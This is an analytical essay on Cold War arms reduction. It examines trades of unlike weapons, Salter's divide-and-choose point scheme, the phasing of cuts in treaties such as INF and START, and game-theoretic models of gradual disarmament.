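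Even these offers, which Moscow never accepted, probably favoured the United States when measured as a share of each country's stock, since it had about eight times as many warheads. If it also had eight times as much uranium, giving up 50,000 kilograms in return for a Soviet cut of 40,000 would have taken a share of the Soviet stock more than six times as large as the American one.

Foster's bomber plan of 1962 was the simplest of these exchanges. An international group would have verified the destruction of 30 American B-47s and 30 Soviet Badgers a month, twice the rate in an earlier version, until each side had lost 720.

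Each government had only to decide whether it would give up 720 of its own bombers to eliminate 720 of the other side's, without agreeing that an American B-47 was worth a Soviet Badger. This was easy for the United States because it was already retiring the B-47, but the Soviet Union kept the Badger in service for about another 30 years. When the Americans publicly offered a smaller version of the trade in 1964, the Soviet side dismissed it as a way of scrapping obsolete aircraft.

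### NATO's offer for a Soviet tank army

The most ambitious attempt to trade unlike weapons came at the Vienna talks on forces in Central Europe. In November 1973, NATO had proposed that 68,000 Soviet and 29,000 American soldiers withdraw in the first phase. The Soviets would withdraw a tank army of five divisions with 1,700 tanks, while the Americans would leave their equipment behind.

In July 1973, according to State Department records, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told his staff that it was impossible to demand a tank army in exchange for 29,000 soldiers. An aide replied, "We can ask." Ten days later Kissinger told the British defence minister that no Soviet negotiator could persuade the Politburo to accept such a deal.

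NATO (1971) papers mention American studies of a "mixed package" of reductions. In July 1973 the United States told its allies about a package of nuclear cuts, later called Option III. It would have withdrawn 1,000 warheads, 36 launchers for Pershing ballistic missiles, and 54 F-4 aircraft that could carry nuclear bombs. According to an American options paper in the Ford Library, NATO was ahead in nuclear forces, so cutting them would offset the larger Eastern cuts in tanks and men.

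The two halves of the trade look surprisingly even as shares of what each country had. The United States had about 5,000 warheads in the area, so it would withdraw 20 percent of them. The Soviet Union had about 9,100 tanks there, according to CIA (1974), so it would withdraw 19 percent.

But American officials put a low value on much of what they were offering. At a National Security Council meeting in January 1975, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger wanted to offer 2,000 warheads. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already recommended removing 1,600 as part of a reorganisation. Their chairman, General George Brown, called the stated basis for the military's requirements "indefensible", because the target lists included mobile command posts that nobody could find. Schlesinger added that the United States could quickly bring warheads back in an emergency.

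They valued the tank army much more. William Colby, the director of the CIA, told the meeting that Soviet generals thought they could launch a major offensive without reinforcements, and that losing an army would probably force them to change their plan. Schlesinger also wanted tanks included because he thought the United States could barely verify a withdrawal of soldiers alone.

Kissinger persuaded President Ford to hold back the second thousand warheads. He feared that the allies would suspect a secret deal with Moscow, and that the Soviet Union would wait for a better offer if it knew one was coming. He didn't expect the smaller package to succeed, but thought the Soviets could not ignore it. He also pointed out that any cut would set a ceiling, so withdrawing 54 F-4s mattered less than promising not to bring in more.

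It took almost another year to agree on the terms with the allies. West Germany feared any arrangement that might limit the size of its own army. Officials in Washington were also still discussing in October 1975 whether the deal should limit Soviet nuclear systems and American tanks, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975).

On 16 December 1975 the American delegate, Stanley Resor, finally presented the package in Vienna. He called it a unique offer that would not lead to further nuclear cuts. It depended on the East accepting the whole Western programme, including the equal ceiling on ground troops. Four days earlier, Kissinger had told German television that modernisation had made some of the weapons dispensable, which is unlikely to have made them more attractive to the Soviet Union as a concession.

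The Soviet delegate, Khlestov, promised to study the offer but observed that it covered only American weapons and left the other Western countries free to add aircraft and nuclear delivery vehicles. In January Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, told Kissinger that he welcomed the inclusion of nuclear weapons but could not accept the attached condition. The East made its counterproposal in February 1976, and Scowcroft summarised the terms for Ford in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*.

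| | Western offer, December 1975 | Eastern reply, February 1976 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet soldiers withdrawn | 68,000 | 23,000 to 35,000 |
| American soldiers withdrawn | 29,000 | 20,000 to 30,000 |
| Tanks | 1,700 Soviet | 300 from each side |
| Nuclear-capable aircraft | 54 American | 54 from each side |
| Ballistic missile launchers | 36 American | The same number from each side, not specified |
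| Other weapons | 1,000 American warheads | 36 air defence launchers from each side, and the warheads belonging to the withdrawn systems |
| Next phase | Equal ceiling for both alliances | Equal percentage cuts for all participants |

The Eastern reply proposed that both sides withdraw the same kinds of weapons, instead of trading American nuclear systems for a Soviet tank army. Scowcroft saw some progress, since the Soviet Union now accepted that it and the United States should withdraw forces first. But he objected that if Moscow withdrew as many nuclear systems as Washington, the United States would no longer get the tank army's withdrawal in exchange for its own nuclear systems. The United States would also have to give up 300 tanks when it already had few, and the East would keep its lead.

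The trade easily passed the test of each side's own valuation for the West, which would have lost weapons it could spare and been rid of the army it feared most. Soviet planners would have lost part of their main attacking force and still faced about 4,000 warheads in the area, so their refusal is not surprising.

A better trade may have been possible. In October 1973, American intelligence agencies concluded that Moscow would probably accept somewhat larger Soviet withdrawals in return for the removal of some nuclear weapons, but would not agree in advance to an equal ceiling. The United States could have offered to remove twice as many warheads while giving up little, or asked for fewer tanks. Instead, the West made its offer conditional on Soviet agreement to an equal ceiling.

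### The dispute over troop numbers

The West tied its exchange of 1,000 warheads for 1,700 tanks to an equal ceiling on troops. The whole deal then depended on the two sides agreeing how many soldiers each had, because that count determined how many would have to leave. The exchange alone would not have required such an agreement.

The West's own count was shaky. In July 1973, as Washington was settling its position, the CIA reported at least 70,000 more Soviet ground troops in the area than it had previously estimated, a difference larger than the entire tank army. Two White House aides told Kissinger that the data were "turning to jelly".

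In June 1976 the Warsaw Pact said it had 987,300 ground and air force troops in the area. NATO's estimate of Pact strength was 174,700 higher, a difference of more than two and a half tank armies. The Pact's total was only a few thousand above what NATO had declared for itself, so it supported the Pact's claim of parity.

Part of the gap may have come from different counting rules. Eastern negotiators wanted to leave out soldiers doing jobs that civilians did in NATO armies, and those in schools and clubs. They also wanted either to count a West German reserve force or to exclude an Eastern force of similar size. These points are arguable, but the East refused to explain its figures until the West produced its own. In December 1976 the West reported 921,000 troops. This figure left out the French forces in Germany, because France refused to be included, and Khlestov immediately asked about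 them.

In December 1979, when NATO decided to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe, it replaced the mixed offer with a proposal to withdraw 13,000 American and 30,000 Soviet soldiers and leave all weapons for later. According to Brady, the East replied in July 1980 that it would withdraw 20,000. It regarded the argument over data as a Western excuse for delay. In 1985 the West offered a small first withdrawal without agreed figures, in return for stricter inspection, but this did not produce a treaty either.

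When the talks closed in February 1989, after more than fifteen years, the two sides still disagreed about which had more troops. Shortly before, the Warsaw Pact had published its own figures for the whole of Europe, which the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* compared with NATO's. The Pact counted 3.6 million troops on its own side and 3.7 million on NATO's, while NATO counted 3.1 million for the Pact and 2.2 million for itself, mainly because it used a different definition. But the Pact reported having 59,500 tanks, 8,000 more than NATO had estimated.

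### Divide and choose

In Vienna the West chose both the Soviet weapons it wanted withdrawn and the American ones it would give in return. Under divide and choose, each side assigns values to its own weapons and the other side picks which are destroyed. The method comes from a way for two children to share a cake. One cuts it and the other chooses a piece first, so the child who cuts has a reason to make the pieces equal.

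In *A bargaining model for disarmament negotiations* (1963), Eugene Singer, an economist at Princeton, applied the idea to disarmament. He thought that ordinary verbal bargaining could not cope with thousands of different classes of weapon. In the 1980s Stephen Salter, a professor of engineering at Edinburgh, developed a fuller plan, which Spencer (1985), in *New Proposal Would Cut Through Arms Asymmetries*, describes:

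1. Each side lists all its nuclear weapons and divides 100 points among them according to how useful it thinks they are.
2. The two sides agree on the size of the first cut, perhaps 1 point.
3. Each side picks weapons worth that many points from the other's list, and their owner destroys them.
4. Both sides revise their points so that the remaining weapons again total 100, and start another round.

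Salter expected the most dangerous weapons to go first. An accurate missile in a vulnerable silo frightens the other side because it is useful mainly for striking first. Its owner knows it might not survive an attack, and so may give it few points. A missile on a submarine, by contrast, makes its owner feel safe and is less useful for a surprise attack.

The same method can cover conventional forces. Suppose A gives its 1,000 missiles 40 points and its 50 divisions 60. B sees the missiles as 60 percent of the threat from A and the divisions as 40 percent. In a round that removes 10 points, B can have either a quarter of A's missiles or a sixth of A's divisions destroyed. Destroying the missiles would reduce the threat by 15 percent and destroying the divisions by about 7, so B picks 250 missiles, which A counts as 10 percent of its strength.

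Now suppose B gives its 100 divisions 40 points and its 500 missiles 60, while A sees the divisions as 60 percent of the threat. A picks 25 divisions. The results of the round are:

| | Before | After | Own loss | Fall in threat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Side A | 1,000 missiles, 50 divisions | 750 missiles, 50 divisions | 10 percent | 15 percent |
| Side B | 500 missiles, 100 divisions | 500 missiles, 75 divisions | 10 percent | 15 percent |

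Each side believes it has come out ahead, and both leads have fallen from 2:1 to 1.5:1. This is roughly the bargain that the United States and the Soviet Union failed to find in 1962.

The chooser can always reduce the threat by at least 10 percent. The owner's points and the chooser's estimates of the threat each add up to 100, so the threat per point averages 1, and the chooser can start with the weapons that have the most threat per point. If the two sides agree exactly about every weapon, each loses 10 percent and sees the threat fall by 10 percent. The more they disagree, the more both gain. When one child cuts a cake and the other chooses, the chooser has an advantage, as *Information Theoretic cutting of a cake* (2012) points out. Salter's plan avoids this because each side both cuts and chooses.

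### What a side gains or loses by misstating its values

A might try to protect its missiles by giving them more points than it thinks they are worth. The table shows the result of a 10-point round if the missiles' true value to A is 40 and B still sees them as 60 percent of the threat.

| Points A gives its missiles | What B picks | A's true loss | Fall in threat to B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
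| 30 | 333 missiles | 13.3 percent | 20 percent |
| 40, the true value | 250 missiles | 10 percent | 15 percent |
| 55 | 182 missiles | 7.3 percent | 10.9 percent |
| 70 | 17 divisions | 20 percent | 13.3 percent |

A gains by moderately exaggerating the missiles' value. If it assigns them 55 points, B still prefers the missiles but gets fewer of them. If it assigns them 70, B does better by choosing divisions, so it takes a third of A's army, and A loses twice as much as it would have by being honest. B switches to divisions when A's figure passes 60, which is B's own estimate.

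A can therefore gain from lying only if it knows fairly well what B fears, and a small mistake near the turning point causes A a large loss. Whether or not A judges correctly, the threat to B falls by at least 10 percent in every row, so A can at most take away the extra benefit that B would have had from an honest list. This is better than a common scale, where a government that wins the argument over the weights can leave its rival worse off.

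### Weapons that work only together

The example assumes that the value of a force is the sum of the values of its parts. *Information Theoretic cutting of a cake* makes the same assumption about cakes, where it is more reasonable.

Suppose A's bombers can reach B only if tanker aircraft refuel them on the way, and the two together are worth 50 points. If A assigns 25 points to the bombers and 25 to the tankers, B can use its 10 points to remove two fifths of the tankers. Two fifths of the bombers are then useless, so A loses 20 points' worth of strength to a 10-point cut. Any other split is worse for A, because B can use the same 10 points to remove a larger share of whichever type of aircraft has fewer points.

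The obvious solution is to let the owner group them, so that B has to pick bombers and their tankers as a single package. Peter Lewis, who proposed several extensions of Salter's plan, has each country divide its forces into packages of this kind. Grouping works less well for a command centre or an early-warning radar on which almost the whole force depends. A would have to exclude these from the bargaining, and B might reasonably worry that A would want to exclude other things too.

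### Values that change after each round

Revising the points after each round lets A give more points to each remaining missile as its missiles become scarcer, which a fixed scale does not allow. Under Salter's rule for new weapons, a side could introduce them if it gave them a point value, but the other side could then remove weapons worth the same number of points, including the new ones. To keep its new missiles, a government would have to give them a high point value, which would let the other side remove more of its old ones.

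But a series of acceptable rounds can still leave a country without a reliable deterrent. In the earlier example, each side needed 200 missiles to keep one. If B is down to 200 missiles and gives them 95 of its 100 points, A can still use 10 points to remove 21 of them, and B's deterrent fails. B can stop at that point, since the method requires consent at every round. Lewis would instead set aside a minimum force for each country and bargain only over the rest. The parties would then have to agree on the minimum, the question that stalled the debate on the nuclear umbrella from 1962 to 1964.

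### Allies, third states and hidden stocks

If the two sides are alliances, each has to agree on a single list of points for its weapons. American and West German officials would have given different numbers of points to the warheads in West Germany and to the West German army. After the United States first described Option III to its allies, NATO took almost two and a half years to present a package with three American items in it. Agreeing on points for every weapon in the alliance would surely have been harder.

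Lewis suggested that 100 countries could take part, each dividing its forces into 10,000 packages and picking one package from each of the other 99 countries. Every country would lose about 1 percent of its forces each round. But a country's allies would probably pick its least useful packages, so a state with many allies would lose less than a state with few. He allowed for groups of allies to take part as one, but that brings back the problem of the single list.

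Each round would strengthen a country outside the scheme, such as China in the 1980s, relative to both participants, but this is true of any arms reduction between two states.

Hidden weapons do less damage at first than one might expect. Suppose A suspects that B has left weapons off its list that would add a fifth to the total threat. Destroying the 25 divisions then reduces the threat by 12.5 percent instead of 15, which is still more than the 10 percent A gives up. The hidden weapons would have to add half to the total before A's gain disappeared. But hidden weapons stay off the list in every round, so their share of what remains grows.

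### Why no government has used it

Spencer reported in 1985 that nobody had organised arms control negotiations this way, and no government appears to have done so since. All the arguments for the method therefore rest on examples like those above.

The main obstacle is probably that a government would have to let its rival decide which of its weapons to destroy. The Federation of American Scientists (1979) published an alternative scheme for annual percentage cuts, and counted it as an advantage that the Defense Department could choose what to dismantle each year after seeing what the Soviet Union had cut. A military would accept this much more readily. It also allows both sides to scrap weapons they were going to retire anyway.

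An honest list also helps an enemy, because it shows which weapons a government relies on most. The government could disguise how much it values each weapon, but it would then risk losing ones it would rather keep.

Lewis thought the method would move the conflict inside each country, where the armed services would argue over points and the president could settle the matter. The record of January 1975 gives this some support. General Brown got the Joint Chiefs to accept a cut of 2,000 warheads "with some arm twisting", and Ford then decided how many to offer. But the Chiefs already thought most of those warheads unnecessary, and they knew exactly what they would be giving up. It would be much harder to get them to agree to a list from which Soviet generals could pick.

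## Dividing the reductions into steps

Two sides that have agreed on what each will destroy can't destroy it all at the same moment. Suppose the agreement sets equal ceilings of 350 missiles and 35 divisions. If Side A finishes its cuts before Side B begins, B temporarily leads by 150 missiles and 65 divisions and has less reason than before to disarm.

Dividing the cuts into three equal steps makes this less dangerous:

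| | A's missiles | B's missiles | A's divisions | B's divisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 100 |
| After step 1 | 783 | 450 | 45 | 78 |
| After step 2 | 567 | 400 | 40 | 57 |
| After step 3 | 350 | 350 | 35 | 35 |

At the end of each step, A's lead in missiles equals B's lead in divisions. After the first step, both leads are 1.74 to 1.

The remaining danger is that one state gains an advantage within a step. If A always moves first, it stays ahead in missiles through the first two steps, but in the third it drops to 350 missiles and 35 divisions while B still has 400 and 57. B temporarily leads by 50 missiles and 22 divisions, a third of what its lead would have been without steps. With ten steps, the lead would be 15 missiles and 6 or 7 divisions.

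The last steps are the riskiest, because by then each side has given up most of the lead that protected it earlier. Letting B go first would only shift the risk to B, since A would briefly have 567 missiles to B's 350 and 40 divisions to B's 35.

Small steps don't help if the schedule starts with the wrong category. If missiles were cut first, A would still lose its whole lead before B gave up a single division.

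### Yearly steps and supervised depots

The American outline of 1962 divided its first-stage cut of 30 percent into three one-year steps. According to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, each step would remove 10 percent of what a party had on an agreed starting date. A party with 1,000 missiles would therefore give up 100 every year, instead of 100, then 90, then 81.

Each year had two parts. In the first, the parties would move that year's weapons into depots under the supervision of the International Disarmament Organization. In the second, they would destroy the weapons or convert them to peaceful uses.

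The depots solve much of the problem of who goes first, because neither side has to destroy anything until inspectors have seen the other side's weapons in storage. If B's weapons don't arrive, A can presumably refuse to go on and take back its own, although the outline does not spell this out. But a government could within hours seize weapons stored on its own territory. The outline left the number and location of the depots to an annex that nobody wrote.

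If one side cheats for a whole year, it gains at most the advantage of the other side's cuts for that year. Suppose A destroys 100 missiles and 5 divisions and B destroys nothing. A then has 900 missiles and 45 divisions against B's 500 and 100, which is worse for A than before but probably not disastrous. If the whole 30 percent had been due at once, A would have 700 missiles and 35 divisions.

The outline treated soldiers differently from weapons. Each year the United States and the Soviet Union would make a third of the cut each country needed to reach 2.1 million soldiers. The United States, starting from 2.8 million, would discharge about 233,000 a year. The Soviet Union would discharge 500,000 a year if it started from 3.6 million, the upper estimate.

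### Weapons built during the reductions

A reduction schedule achieves little if factories can replace the destroyed weapons, but stopping production completely can affect the two sides unevenly. Aircraft crash and missiles wear out, so a side with older equipment would lose weapons faster than the schedule required. The Soviet draft of 1962 would have stopped production of all nuclear delivery vehicles in the first stage. The American outline would have allowed limited production as long as a party destroyed an extra weapon in the same category for each one it built.

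For example, a party with 1,000 tanks must be down to 900 after a year. If it builds 40, it must destroy 140. If it does this for three years, it destroys 420 old tanks and ends with 700, of which 120 are new.

The Soviet delegation attacked this provision on 1 August 1962. It argued that worn-out delivery vehicles would fill the quota for destruction while better ones came off the production lines, so that "under the guise of disarmament, a renewal of armaments would take place". Five days later, the American delegate, Arthur Dean, called this completely incorrect, but he also changed the proposal (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Sixty-Sixth Meeting*, 1962).

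Under the amended rule, a party could build a weapon only to replace another of the same type. To build a new B-52 bomber, it would have to destroy an old B-52 or prove that one had crashed, and it could not replace a B-52 with a Minuteman missile. The parties could not build or test new types of weapons or expand their arms factories. Dean pointed out that the rule also removed the need to define "destructive capability", since each weapon would replace an identical one.

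The objection was largely valid for the April text, whose categories were broad. The amendment resolved most of the objection. Stevenson (1962) circulated the amendment to the UN in November, together with the outline, in *Question of General and Complete Disarmament*.

A freeze on weapon types still favours whichever side has the better types when it begins. The United States was about to deploy the Minuteman, so a treaty taking effect a year later would have suited it better than one taking effect at once. Dean conceded that the parties would also need further rules on spare parts, so that none of them could improve weapons while claiming to repair them.

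### When equal percentages cross a threshold

Yearly steps limit how far one side can fall behind the other, but a side can still fall below the minimum it needs, even if both comply perfectly.

Suppose A needs 30 divisions to hold its front. It also needs 50 of its missiles to survive an attack, and only a tenth of them would. Keeping that share fixed is reasonable because the number of B's missiles falls at the same rate as A's. The table applies the American plan, with the second-stage cut of half the remainder spread evenly over three years.

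| Year | A's divisions | B's divisions | A's missiles | A's missiles after an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 | 45 | 90 | 900 | 90 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 800 | 80 |
| 3 | 35 | 70 | 700 | 70 |
| 4 | 29 | 58 | 583 | 58 |
| 5 | 23 | 47 | 467 | 47 |
| 6 | 17 | 35 | 350 | 35 |

The first stage does no harm by these standards, but A can no longer hold its front in year 4 and loses its deterrent in year 5. Apart from rounding, B has twice as many divisions as A throughout, so anyone who checked only that ratio would approve every step.

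The defence of the front fails because the front stays the same length while the armies shrink. On a 700-kilometre front, each division would have to cover 20 kilometres after the first stage and 40 after the second.

A drafter can estimate the minimum forces each side needs and compare that estimate with what the side retains after every step. When one side gets close to its minimum, the reductions can no longer be proportional, and the other side has to make most of them for a while.

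At very low levels the problem probably goes away again. If A had two divisions and B had four, B could cross the frontier almost anywhere but could hardly occupy A's territory. A programme of complete disarmament would therefore be most dangerous partway through.

### How proportional cuts would have affected NATO

In the late 1980s, analysts at RAND studied this problem for NATO's front in Germany. Thomson's *An Unfavorable Situation* (1988) summarised the results of many war simulations. It drew partly on *Conventional Arms Control Revisited*, a RAND study he had written with Nanette Gantz the year before, which assessed when arms control could help NATO meet its defence needs.

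Thomson started from the length of the front, about 650 kilometres. Armies in the Second World War had usually needed a division for every 10 kilometres, but weapons had since gained range and firepower, and analysts now estimated one division for every 25 to 30 kilometres. At 30 kilometres per division, NATO needed about 22 armoured division equivalents just to cover the line.

Forces above the minimum were available as reserves, and these mattered most in the simulations. The Warsaw Pact would attack in a few places, and NATO would send reserves to stop it. If NATO ran out, its commander had to thin the line elsewhere, and the Pact broke through. In many simulations the Pact had about twice NATO's strength and the two sides lost forces in about that ratio, which should have produced a stalemate. NATO usually lost anyway because its reserves ran out first.

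In Thomson's main example, the Pact prepares for ten days before the war and NATO for five. The Pact's overall lead is about 2 to 1, but its lead in forces above the 22-division minimum is about 4 to 1. If both ratios are exact, NATO has 33 divisions and the Pact has 66. Equal percentage cuts then have the following effect:

| Cut on both sides | NATO's divisions | Pact's divisions | NATO above minimum | Pact above minimum | Ratio above minimum |
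| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33 | 66 | 11 | 44 | 4 to 1 |
| 10 percent | 29.7 | 59.4 | 7.7 | 37.4 | 4.9 to 1 |
| 20 percent | 26.4 | 52.8 | 4.4 | 30.8 | 7 to 1 |
| 30 percent | 23.1 | 46.2 | 1.1 | 24.2 | 22 to 1 |

Every division NATO gives up comes out of its reserve. Cutting its army by 10 percent therefore cuts its reserve by 30 percent, and a 30 percent cut in the army, as in the first stage of the 1962 American plan, removes 90 percent of the reserve. To keep the ratio of reserves at 4 to 1, the Warsaw Pact would have to give up four divisions for every one NATO gives up.

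A small reduction would do little even on much better terms. Blackwill and Thomson (1987), in *A Countdown for Conventional Arms Control*, rejected a trade of one American division for six Soviet ones. In the example above, this trade would leave NATO with 10 divisions in reserve and the Pact with 38, improving the ratio only from 4:1 to 3.8:1. They thought small reductions would be "worse than nothing", partly because such an agreement might restrict American reinforcements in a crisis.

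They recommended equal ceilings of 20,000 tanks and 15,000 artillery pieces between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Pact would have to eliminate about 30,000 tanks and 25,000 artillery pieces, and NATO about 4,000 tanks and 2,000 artillery pieces. Robert Blackwill had recently led the American delegation at the Vienna talks, so he knew how unlikely Moscow was to agree. He and his co-author expected no early acceptance, but the 1990 treaty set the same tank ceiling they had proposed.

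This makes such a deal hard to divide into steps. If both sides begin with small cuts, the early ones might leave NATO worse off even though the whole programme would make it much safer. The obvious solution is for the side with larger forces to cut deeply before the other side cuts at all.

Like Lussier's force ratios, Thomson's results depended mainly on assumptions about who would fight and how soon. If the East European armies stayed out or fought badly, NATO generally held. With three weeks or more to prepare, it could often fight the Pact to a standstill. Other American analysts, such as Joshua Epstein, were more optimistic about NATO's chances. But even from a more favourable starting point, proportional cuts would still use up the reserve, though later.

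The minimum was uncertain. Davis, Howe and colleagues (1989), in *Variables Affecting Central-Region Stability*, found "flatly contradictory rules of thumb" and no clear threshold. Their illustrative estimate was 27 equivalent divisions with about 8,000 tanks, but they thought reasonable people could put it anywhere from the low 20s to the mid 30s. If the minimum was 27 divisions, a cut of less than a fifth would use up the whole reserve of a NATO army of 33.

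These estimates applied even if the two sides had equal forces, as both alliances were by then proposing. *Simulated Central Region Conflicts at Nominal Parity and Low Force Levels* (Wild, Howe and Davis, 1989) reports simulations and war games with mostly equal forces, ranging from 45 down to 18 equivalent divisions. The Pact had difficulty doing well at any level between 45 and 27 divisions.

Below that, small imbalances became more dangerous. Davis and colleagues considered a case where each side had 18 divisions assigned to the front, but the Pact got its forces there sooner and briefly led by 1.5 to 1. It could then build a local lead of 3 or 4 to 1 in three or four sectors, compared with one or two if the forces were equal. A temporary lead can therefore decide a war between small armies even if it would hardly matter between large ones, which is another reason to make the later steps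 of a schedule smaller.

Davis and colleagues were still fairly optimistic about low force levels. In their preliminary simulations, NATO could sometimes defend itself with 18 divisions, especially if it was willing to give up ground temporarily and counterattack. West Germany would have found this very hard to accept, since the ground given up would have been German. Davis and colleagues also noted that holding a line takes many soldiers but not necessarily many tanks, so an army could cut tanks faster than infantry without opening gaps in its line.

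One recommendation was to remove equipment useful mainly for attack, such as bridging equipment and large forward stocks of artillery ammunition, and to withdraw Soviet forces from Eastern Europe before others. Making these cuts early makes the rest of the schedule safer, because an attacker then needs longer to prepare, which gives the defender more time to respond.

### Interim limits in later treaties

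The main reduction treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union set equal ceilings rather than requiring equal percentage cuts, and two of them also set equal ceilings for intermediate dates.

The treaty of 1987 on intermediate-range missiles, usually called the INF treaty, abolished all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. For those with ranges above 1,000 kilometres, it set an interim limit 29 months after it took effect:

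| | Soviet Union | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployed in November 1987 | 470 missiles with 1,280 warheads | 429 missiles with 429 warheads |
| Limit on deployed missiles after 29 months | 180 warheads | 180 warheads |
| Limit after three years | None left | None left |

The interim limit allowed each side the same number of warheads. The main Soviet missile, the SS-20, carried three warheads, so the Soviet Union could have kept 60 SS-20s while the United States kept 180 single-warhead missiles. Another limit, of 200 warheads on each side, included missiles in storage.

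The treaty also controlled which missiles each side eliminated first. The United States had slow cruise missiles and fast Pershing II ballistic missiles, which the Soviet Union feared more. During the first phase, ballistic missiles could not become a larger share of either side's remaining force than they had been in 1987. For the United States that share was 36 percent, so it could keep at most 71 Pershing IIs among its last 200 missiles.

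The Cato Institute, an American think tank, described the treaty as an example of "asymmetrical reductions", in which the stronger side cuts more to reach parity. The Soviet Union eventually destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. But the treaty's interim limit on the longer-range missiles took effect only after more than two years, and until then one side could have destroyed most of its own while the other waited.

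The START treaty of 1991 spread its cuts over seven years, with limits after three, five and seven:

| | United States, 1990 | Soviet Union, 1990 | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 7 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missiles and heavy bombers | 2,246 | 2,500 | 2,100 | 1,900 | 1,600 |
| Warheads under the counting rules | 10,563 | 10,271 | 9,150 | 7,950 | 6,000 |
| Of these, on ballistic missiles | 8,210 | 9,416 | 8,050 | 6,750 | 4,900 |
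| Missile throw-weight, tonnes | 2,361 | 6,626 | No limit | No limit | 3,600 |

The ceilings in the first three rows were the same for both sides at every phase, but the throw-weight ceilings were equal only at the end. The Soviet Union could therefore have kept its lead in throw-weight for nearly seven years, and a strict reader of paragraph 5 might object to that. In an accompanying letter, it promised to eliminate at least 22 launchers for its heaviest missiles every year, which would halve that force over the seven years and gradually remove much of the excess throw-weight.

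The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe required each country to complete 25 percent of its reductions in each category within 16 months, 60 percent within 28 months and all of them within 40. The 1993 chemical weapons convention required each country with chemical weapons to destroy 1 percent of its most dangerous category within three years of the convention taking effect, 20 percent within five, 45 percent within seven and all of it within ten.

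New START, signed in 2010, gave the United States and Russia seven years to get down to 1,550 warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with no interim limits. This was probably good enough because the cuts were modest and both sides would still have far more weapons than they needed for deterrence throughout.

New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, which ended the last treaty limits on the number of American and Russian nuclear weapons. The INF treaty had ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew, and Russia left the treaty on conventional forces in 2023. The limits still in force between them in 2026 are mainly bans on particular weapons and activities. They include the chemical weapons convention, the ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and a 1974 treaty that caps underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

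### What each step reveals

Comparing forces at the end of each step assumes that each side knows what the other has. In the mid-1960s the US disarmament agency hired Mathematica, a consulting firm in Princeton, to study what happens when they don't. Mathematica brought together game theorists including Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. They wrote a series of reports between 1966 and 1968, including Aumann and Maschler's *Game Theoretic Aspects of Gradual Disarmament*.

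Gradual disarmament has been modelled as a repeated game with incomplete information. Two players face the same choices many times, and one of them knows something important that the other can only infer from its moves. The informed player benefits from acting on this information but reveals it by doing so.

In a simple example, B has two types of missile, X and Y, and only one of them works. B knows which one, while A thinks each is equally likely to work. Every year B asks to keep one type, and A decides which type to allow without knowing B's request. B gains a point if it asks for the type that works and A allows it.

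If B always asks for the working type, A learns from the first request which type works and never allows it again. B does better to ignore what it knows and choose at random. A then learns nothing, so B gets the type it asked for half the time, and in half of those cases it is the working type. B gains a point in one year out of four, which is the best it can guarantee over a long series.

Aumann and Maschler proved a general result for such games when one side's gain is the other's loss. Their result uses a curve showing the payoff that the informed player could guarantee by ignoring its information, for each belief the other side might hold. The lowest concave curve (one that never sags) lying on or above this curve shows the most the player can guarantee in the long run. The player should never use what it knows if the original curve is already concave, as in the missile example, but it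 does better by revealing part or all of its information if the curve sags.

Each reduction step also reveals something about which weapons a government values. A government that offers its bombers without much argument suggests that it has something better, so it may haggle over weapons it doesn't need in order to hide which ones it does. Using more steps makes each one safer but reveals more to the other side. The zero-sum assumption is a serious weakness, because disarmament makes sense only if both sides can gain. The group also studied games in which both sides can gain, but the results were less complete.

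### Disarmament games

*Disarmament Games* (2017), by the Duke University computer scientists Deng and Conitzer, considers a different problem, in which both sides know everything but either can stop disarming whenever stopping benefits it. The players take turns permanently giving up some of their possible actions. When one of them declines to give up anything, disarmament ends and they play the game with the actions that remain.

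A player's security level is the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. Deng and Conitzer proved that a sequence of steps can be sustained if, whenever a player is about to move, its security level is no higher than its payoff from completing the sequence. If its security level is higher, it does better to stop. The other player deters deviation by threatening to respond as harshly as it can with what it has left.

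In the follow-up paper, *Disarmament Games with Resources* (Deng and Conitzer, 2018), players give up weapons instead of actions. In one example, each side has a single weapon that, when used, gives its owner 1 point and takes 2 from the other side. Both sides use it, so each ends up with 1 − 2 = −1. Both would be better off without the weapons, with 0 each, but if A gave up its weapon first, B would keep its own and end up with 1.

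If the weapon is divisible, the two sides can take turns halving what they have. The table shows what each side would get if disarmament stopped after a given turn.

| | A keeps | B keeps | A's payoff | B's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | All | All | −1 | −1 |
| A halves | 1/2 | All | −1.5 | 0 |
| B halves | 1/2 | 1/2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A halves again | 1/4 | 1/2 | −0.75 | 0 |
| B halves again | 1/4 | 1/4 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

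B gets zero from complete disarmament and never more than zero by stopping, so it has no reason to stop. If A had given up three quarters of its weapon on the first move, B could have stopped with 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. A can therefore safely go down to half of B's holding, but no further.

The own-security test differs from the balance criterion. A's first move leaves it at −1.5, worse off than when it started, so the schedule fails the own-security test even though neither side has a reason to abandon it. With a first cut of a tenth, A would fall only to −1.1. If both sides cut by the same fraction at the same time, neither would fall. Putting weapons in depots before destroying them comes close to such a simultaneous cut.

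Neither side must know in advance which step is the last, because whoever moved last would keep its weapons, and the other side would foresee this. Deng and Conitzer suggest making a random draw after each step, with a small chance that disarmament ends there. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, both sides will keep cutting if the chance of ending is small and no single step removes more than about two thirds of what is left.

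When players can cut weapons by fractions, they can reach almost any outcome that gives each of them more than its initial security level, and they can get close to it in a reasonable number of rounds. When they have to give up whole weapons, deciding whether a workable sequence exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the number of weapons grows. This favours cutting every category a little at a time over abolishing one category after another.

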